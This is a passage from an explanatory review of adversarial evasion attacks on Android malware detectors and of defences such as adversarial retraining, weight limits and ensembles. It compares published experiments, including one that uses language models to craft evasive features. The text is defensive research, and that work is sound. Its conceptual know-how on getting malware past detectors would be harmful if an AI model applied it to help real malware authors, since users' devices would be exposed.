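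### Two features that work only together

A single hidden neuron is enough to make the saliency-guided attack miss an evasion. Suppose an app lacks the manifest features P and Q, and the network contains the neuron

h = max(0, 2P + 2Q − 3)

The benign score is 5h and the malicious score is fixed at 2.

| Features added | h | Benign minus malicious score | Benign probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
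| P | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Q | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| P and Q | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |

Adding both features evades the network. But before either is added, the sum inside the neuron is −3, so a small change in P or Q doesn't affect the output and both gradients are zero. The attack stops when no gradient is positive, so it fails without adding anything. Rescaling the scores can fix gradients that round to zero, as in a distilled network, but these gradients are exactly zero. Testing each feature on its own wouldn't help either. The attacker would have to test pairs, and 233,700 features form about 27 billion pairs.

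In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) prove that finding the best set of changes to discrete inputs is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. If the changes have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible target-class probability. The neuron above does not meet this condition, because adding Q has no effect on its own but raises the benign probability by 0.83 once P is present.

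Greedy search could miss an evasion even with diminishing returns. If the best set gave a benign probability of 0.70, greedy search would be guaranteed to reach only 0.44, and the network would still detect the app at that level. Lei and colleagues proved diminishing returns for two simplified kinds of text classifier, not for networks like those trained on Drebin. Also, their guarantee applies to an attack that measures the actual effect of each change, whereas the Drebin attack relies on gradients.

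Retraining could hide an evasion in a similar way. If the neuron's constant is +0.1 instead of −3, the neuron is slightly active before the attack, so the attack follows a positive gradient, adds P and succeeds. Training on this altered app as malware pushes the constant down, because the neuron raises the benign score. If the constant drops to −0.1 and nothing else changes, the neuron is off at the start and both gradients are zero. The attack then fails, although adding P alone would still evade the network. This may be rare, because a real network has 400 hidden neurons and the others would usually give the attack a gradient to follow, but Grosse and colleagues' results can't rule it out.

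Adversarial training has caused a related problem in image networks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) shows that a network trained on one-step examples can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by becoming so curved near the training images that the one-step attack produces only weak examples. On Inception v3, a large photo classifier, the one-step attack fooled the undefended network on 69.6% of images and the adversarially trained one on 26.6%. Yet images crafted on a different, undefended network fooled the trained one 36.3% of the time. An attack with full knowledge of a network should do better than one without it, so 26.6% was too low a measure of the trained network's vulnerability.

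One-round retraining is less likely to produce misleading gradients. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, the attack used the network's current gradients throughout training, so misleading gradients weakened the attack and directly lowered the training loss. Grosse and colleagues generated their altered apps before retraining began, so misleading gradients could not lower the loss in this way and could have developed only as a side effect.

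### What a falling rate can mean

A lower misclassification rate can mean that fewer apps can evade the network at all, that evasion takes more than the 20 additions the attack is allowed, or that the attack no longer finds additions that still work. Computing the exact minimum number of additions each app needs to evade the network, with no upper limit, would distinguish these cases.

| Explanation | Smallest number of additions | Share evadable with 20 additions |
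|---|---|---|
| Fewer evasions | none exists for more apps | falls |
| Costlier evasions | rises above 20 for more apps | falls |
| The attack misses them | unchanged | unchanged |

All three can happen at once in different apps. The number of added features needed to evade the network can also rise without exceeding 20. The network has then improved, but the share of apps that could evade it within that limit stays the same.

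*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured exactly how small a change could fool a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, before and after adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues' method. It used a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that there is none. In the 35 cases where the program finished for both networks, the smallest change that worked rose from an average of 0.039 to 0.165 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. This 4.2-fold increase can't come from a weak attack, because the program rules out smaller changes.

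A good gradient attack would have led to nearly the same conclusion, since its averages were 0.042 and 0.18. But in many individual cases, the best adversarial example was 30% to 40% closer to the original image than the one the attack found. An attack's average success is therefore a poor indicator of whether a particular input is safe.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports exact results for another digit classifier. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, 4.38% of the digits had an adversarial example and the rest provably had none. The method could also handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. The Drebin networks have only 400 ReLUs but far more inputs than an image network, so it isn't clear whether an exact calculation would finish.

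Carlini and Wagner point out that attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness and proofs give a lower bound. If the best attack lets 67% of the malware evade the network and a proof shows that 20% cannot evade it, then the share that can evade it is between 67% and 80%. Grosse and colleagues report only the bound from attacks.

### The case for retraining

Crafting 100 altered apps for one round of retraining takes at most 2,000 gradient computations, whereas attacking all 5,560 malicious apps again on every pass would take up to about 111,000 each time. One round can also make evasion somewhat harder, as it did in the outlier-class experiment.

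The strongest argument for retraining concerns repeated rounds. Li and colleagues analysed a procedure that attacks every malicious training example, adds the results to the training data, trains again, and stops only when the attack produces nothing new. The training data then includes the examples that the attack produces against the final classifier. The final training loss is therefore at least as high as the classifier's loss under that attack on the training data, so keeping the training loss low also keeps the loss under attack low.

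With yes-or-no features, the procedure must end eventually because there are only finitely many altered versions. Each app has 10⁸⁹ of them, so this guarantee is of no practical use by itself, but the procedure took only 5 to 20 rounds in Li and colleagues' experiments. On spam emails described by 30 yes-or-no features, it did nearly as well as a much slower method that solves the robust training problem directly. It also made classifiers with 2,000 such features substantially harder to evade.

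Experiments on images also support crafting new adversarial examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the one-step examples crafted on the original network and 17.9% of those crafted on itself, so it resisted new examples as well as old ones. Mądry and colleagues crafted stronger, multi-step examples throughout training. Under their strongest attack, their digit network was still 89.3% accurate, but their network for small photographs was only 45.8% accurate, down from 87.3% on unaltered photographs.

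Newer theory also addresses the full min-max problem. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) gives conditions, including sufficiently wide networks, under which alternating gradient steps by two opposing sides converge. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that robust classifiers and optimal attacks computed from a sample approach those for the whole population as the sample grows. Neither result is specific to yes-or-no features or implies that one round is enough.

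Li and colleagues' guarantee has conditions that the Drebin experiment did not meet. It doesn't cover attackers who search better than the attack used in training, although repeating an approximate attack from many random starting points gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. It also fails if the defender removes or reweights altered examples to preserve the balance between malicious and benign data. Grosse and colleagues used a greedy attack from a single starting point, kept each network's malware ratio in the retraining batch, and stopped after one round, when their attack could still find new evasions for about two-thirds of the detected malware.

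## How retrained Android detectors fare in later and stricter tests

Adversarial training can protect Android detectors much better than it did in 2017. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) put networks with Grosse and colleagues' 200-by-200 design through 15 rounds of adversarial training. Two attacks with full knowledge of the hardened networks then succeeded on only 7% and 17% of the malware. But the protection depended on which changes the attacker could make. When the researchers hardened detectors against half of the available changes and then let the attacker use all of them, 91% of the malware evaded detection.

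Later and stricter tests of retrained Android detectors remain scarce. In *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) reported a lack of comprehensive ways to evaluate defences for detectors with yes-or-no features.

### Spreading the weight over more features

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), published the same year as Grosse and colleagues' conference paper, Demontis, Melis and colleagues hardened Drebin's original linear classifier without training it on altered malware. If a few features have very large weights, an attacker needs to change only those. Demontis and colleagues therefore put upper and lower limits on every weight during training, so the classifier had to base its decisions on many features.

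The limits come with a simple guarantee. If an attacker changes k features, then

drop in the malware score ≤ k × largest absolute weight

The largest weight was about 2.5 in the standard classifier and 0.5 in the even-weight version. An app that scores 2.4 above the threshold might evade the standard classifier with a single change, but it would need at least five to evade the even-weight one.

The study tested five levels of attacker:

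1. One who changes nothing.
2. One who runs a commercial obfuscation tool without aiming at the detector.
3. One who knows the features and makes malware resemble benign apps.
4. One who also knows the learning algorithm and trains a substitute detector on other data.
5. One who knows everything, including the weights.

Demontis and colleagues compared the classifiers at a false positive rate of 1% and averaged the results over ten random splits, with separate apps for testing. An attacker with full knowledge could reduce the standard classifier's detection rate to 60% by changing two features, but had to change fifteen to do the same to the even-weight classifier. They call this an improvement of about ten times, though the ratio is 7.5. The even-weight classifier detected slightly less unmodified malware than the standard one.

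These figures are also more trustworthy than an attack's success rate against a neural network, which is only a lower limit on what a better attack could achieve. In a linear classifier, each feature's effect on the score doesn't depend on the other features. The best attack with k changes therefore alters the k permitted features with the largest useful weights, and the researchers used that attack.

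Evenly distributed weights can't protect a detector from an attacker who changes enough features. In the third scenario, the altered malware eventually had nearly the same feature vectors as benign apps.

### A competition with a limit on false alarms

ELSA, an EU project on safe AI, ran a competition for Android malware detectors in 2025 under stricter conditions than most earlier tests. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the rules and their winning entry.

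Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The organisers tested them on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and excluded any detector that flagged more than 1% of the benign ones. In the first track, an automated search used each detector's score to guide changes to the malware's feature vectors. It could add features and remove certain types of feature, up to a limit of 25, 50 or 100 changes. The detector with the highest detection rate at 100 changes won. The second track tested the detectors on modified app files.

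Grosse and colleagues' retraining experiment met only two of these conditions in full:

| Condition in the competition | Did the 2017 experiment meet it? |
|---|---|
| Drebin-style features | Yes |
| A fresh attack on every detector | Yes |
| Separate, newer apps for testing | No, the paper describes no separate test set |
| At most 1% false positives | No, 1.29% to 3.96% before retraining and no figures after it |
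| Detection rate without an attack | Partly, in a chart |
| Several limits on the number of changes | No, only 20 |
| Modified app files | No |

DeepTrust combines two adversarially trained networks. The first was trained against stronger attacks than the second, with changes to up to 100 features per app. If the first network gives an app a malware score of at least 0.78, DeepTrust uses that score. Otherwise, it uses the second network's score if that is at least 0.5. In most of the remaining cases, it goes back to the first network's score. Unlike one-round retraining, the training of both networks kept updating the changes to the apps along with the weights.

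The table shows the share of all malware that each detector caught in the first track. Only the first three detectors entered the competition. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested the others themselves.

| Detector | False positives | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Even-weight linear classifier | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
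| Original Drebin classifier | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepTrust's first network alone | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| DeepTrust's second network alone | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| An ordinary network | 0.38% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |

At 100 changes, DeepTrust detected 19.9% of the malware, 3.7 times the rate of the runner-up, Demontis and colleagues' even-weight classifier. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the margin on DeepTrust's figure is about two percentage points either way. Still, four-fifths of the malware evaded DeepTrust. By the measure used for the 2017 networks, its misclassification rate was about 45% at 25 changes and 75% at 100.

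The limit on false positives matters when judging adversarial training. DeepTrust's first network appears to resist the attack well at 25 changes, but it flagged 85 of the 5,000 benign apps, over the competition's limit of 50. The second network flagged only 22, but it resisted the attack barely better than an ordinary network that flagged 19. In a separate experiment, a network with the same adversarial training settings as the second but a different architecture detected 31.4% of the malware at 25 changes and flagged 53 benign apps. Some of the apparent gain from adversarial training may therefore come from flagging more apps as malware, whether or not they are malicious.

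The same doubt applies to the final ranking. DeepTrust flagged 49 benign apps, nearly the maximum allowed, whereas the even-weight classifier flagged 22. With a lower threshold, the even-weight classifier would have caught at least as much malware, and probably more. The paper doesn't compare detectors at equal false positive rates.

DeepTrust's design may also have steered the search away from useful changes. Suppose a change lowers the first network's score from 0.79 to 0.77, and the second network gives the app 0.95. The score returned to the search then rises from 0.79 to 0.95, so the search may discard a change that brought the app closer to evasion. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues consider this unpredictability a strength. It stops this search, but an adaptive attack designed around the two networks might do better, and the competition didn't include one. Some of the protection is probably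 real, since an altered app has to evade both networks.

### Changing feature vectors and changing working apps

The search in the first track edits a list of ones and zeros, but a malware author has to produce an app that has the new list of features, installs on a phone and still does its harm. Such an app may not exist for some lists.

Demontis and colleagues point out that changing code is riskier than adding manifest entries, because Android checks an app's code and a single mistake can stop the app from running. Added code can also bring in features that the attacker didn't want. Attacks on feature vectors may therefore overstate what malware authors can do, especially if the attacks allow many code changes or removals. This is less of a problem for Grosse and colleagues' results, because they only added manifest features.

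Tests with real app files can make a detector look weaker than it is if they count broken apps as successful evasions. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports that many earlier methods for altering apps often produced files that failed to build, or apps that no longer worked properly. The paper also presents a method that avoids these failures and finds that it evades detectors at scale, so detectors aren't safe just because an attacker has to keep the app working.

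In the competition's second track, the organisers used only changes that they could apply to an app without build errors. Every detector did better there than in the first track:

| Detector | Detected after up to 100 changes to the feature vector | Detected after up to 100 feature changes through the app file |
|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| C-PCT, a network built for regular updates | 0.2% | 35.8% |
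| Even-weight linear classifier | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| Linear classifier with limits on unstable features | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Original Drebin classifier | 0.0% | 3.8% |

DeepTrust was not an official entrant in this track. It detected only eight fewer of the 1,250 malicious apps than it did without an attack. Few of the permitted changes may have affected it, or its jumping scores may have made the search fail again. The attacker in the second track also didn't know which features the detectors used, so the two columns differ in more than the requirement for working apps. An app that builds without errors may still crash or no longer do what its author wanted.

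### Retraining on 200 altered apps

*LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025) tested a short form of retraining much like the one from 2017. Its attack, LAMLAD, uses one language model to add Drebin features to a malicious app's description and another to check whether the result still looks malicious. LAMLAD doesn't use the target detector until the altered features are ready. The attack succeeded on 86% to 98% of the malware that three undefended detectors had caught.

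For the defence, they took 50 altered apps from each of four versions of the attack, labelled all 200 as malicious, added them to the roughly 32,000 original training apps and retrained the detectors. They report that the attack's success rate fell by more than 30% on average. The paper doesn't say whether these are percentage points. They probably are, because it elsewhere describes a drop in a false positive rate from 19.93% to 4.38% as "more than 15%". The difference is small here because the starting rates were so high:

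| Detector | Average success before | Reported fall | Success after, if the fall is in points | Success after, if the fall is relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 94.0% | 31.42% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Neural network | 95.1% | 32.86% | 62.2% | 63.9% |
| Boosted decision trees | 92.9% | 40.27% to 47.99% | 45% to 53% | 48% to 55% |

On either reading, the attack still succeeded on more than 60% of the malware against two of the detectors and on about half against the third.

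Even this partial success is weak evidence of robustness, because Lan and Nait-Abdesselam tested the retrained detectors only against the attack that had produced the training examples. That attack uses no information from the detector, so it couldn't find new weaknesses after retraining. The outlier-class experiment showed that a new network can resist old examples and still fail against a direct attack. LAMLAD's examples remained far more successful after retraining, perhaps because they made up only 0.6% of the training data instead of a third of each batch.

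The paper also gives no false positive rate or accuracy after retraining. The attack used malware from the test set, so the 200 training examples apparently came from there too. They would be at most 5% of the roughly 4,000 malicious test apps, but the detectors may also have recognised other members of the same malware families.

### Fifteen rounds and two kinds of attack

McFadden and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They hardened seven types of detector against one attack, then tested each detector against that attack and one it had not been trained on. Both attacks used full knowledge of the detector and the same set of 3,143 possible changes, each based on a piece of code from a benign app. The greedy attack picks the changes that contribute most to a benign verdict, much as Grosse and colleagues' attack did. The learned attack uses reinforcement learning, improving by trial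 and error as it tries many combinations of changes.

In each of 15 rounds, the researchers attacked the current detector, added the successful evasions to its training data and retrained it. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and two training periods, and tested on malware from the two years after each training period. The table gives the attacks' average success rates on the retrained detectors.

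| Detector | Hardened with the learned attack: tested on the same attack | Hardened with the learned attack: tested on the greedy attack | Hardened with the greedy attack: tested on the same attack | Hardened with the greedy attack: tested on the learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-by-200 network | 7.2% | 17.2% | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| Original Drebin classifier | 9.8% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
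| Even-weight linear classifier | 8.9% | 9.3% | 49.3% | 48.4% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 7.8% | 77.4% |
| Average of all seven | 9.9% | 16.3% | 35.6% | 62.4% |

Most detectors retrained on the learned attack also resisted the greedy attack well. The worst exception was a network called HCC, against which the greedy attack still succeeded 51.2% of the time. Training on the greedy attack gave poor protection against the learned one on average. After this training, the greedy attack succeeded against the random forest, a detector made of many decision trees, only 7.8% of the time, but the learned attack succeeded ten times as often. Testing only with the training attack would therefore have made the detector look much safer than it was. McFadden and colleagues think the greedy attack's examples vary too little because it keeps choosing from a small set of changes. The 2017 attack had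 the same weakness.

The 200-by-200 network did well with either kind of training, which suggests that its design did not cause the poor results of 2017. The extra rounds may not explain the improvement, though, because this version used only 10,000 features and the attacker had a fixed list of changes. The attacker therefore had fewer replacements for a blocked feature than the full Drebin data would offer.

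The researchers also found that a defender can easily stop retraining too early. When they gave the learned attack the same amount of training in every round, it found almost no new evasions after round five. When they doubled its training every five rounds, it kept finding them through round 15. A retraining procedure that ends when the attack finds no new evasions, like the one Li and colleagues analysed, may therefore end while a more intensive attack could still find some.

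The cost in ordinary detection varied between detectors. These are F1 scores in the first month after training:

| Detector | Before hardening | Hardened with the learned attack | Hardened with the greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-by-200 network | 79.4% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Even-weight linear classifier | 78.7% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
| Average of all seven | 80.4% | 74.8% | 77.3% |

Over three years, the hardened detectors did slightly better on average than the originals, but all of them did badly. The average F1 score rose from 26.7% to 29.5% after training on the learned attack. The researchers measured evasion only on the small share of malware that all the detectors had caught. Even without an attack, unhardened detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 64% of 2022 malware and 87% of 2023 malware across the feature sets tested. A low attack success rate does little to protect users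 if the detector misses most new malware anyway.

### New changes and real malware authors

Hardening worked much less well against changes that the detectors had not seen in training. McFadden and colleagues repeated the experiment with half of the available changes. When the attacker had the same half, the learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors hardened with that attack. The success rate rose to 91.3% as they gave the attacker the other half in steps. For detectors hardened with the greedy attack, it rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

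This result probably matters most for real use, since a defender can't anticipate every change malware authors will make. Regular updates can also undo the protection. When the researchers updated hardened detectors every month with ordinary new apps, the success rate of an attack prepared in advance rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding freshly altered malware to each update kept the rate at 0.6%.

None of these studies observed malware authors responding to a hardened detector. Malware authors have no fixed limit of 20 or 100 changes, and they can hide code or download it after installation, which defeats static features. They also usually know less about the detector than the attackers in these tests, though that may not hinder them much. In another of McFadden and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who saw only the detectors' verdicts got 78.8% of the malware past undefended detectors within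 20 tries.

The defence studies also report no results from detectors in commercial use. The closest evidence is *Challenging antivirus against elusive Android malware over time* (Dell'Orco, Valeriani and colleagues, 2025), which tested antivirus products at five intervals on malware hidden inside other apps. The products adapted quickly, but often with poor signatures, the patterns they use to recognise known malware. Some flagged the original host app even when it contained no malware. The study doesn't examine adversarial training, but it shows that a deployed product can catch more altered malware and raise false alarms as a result.
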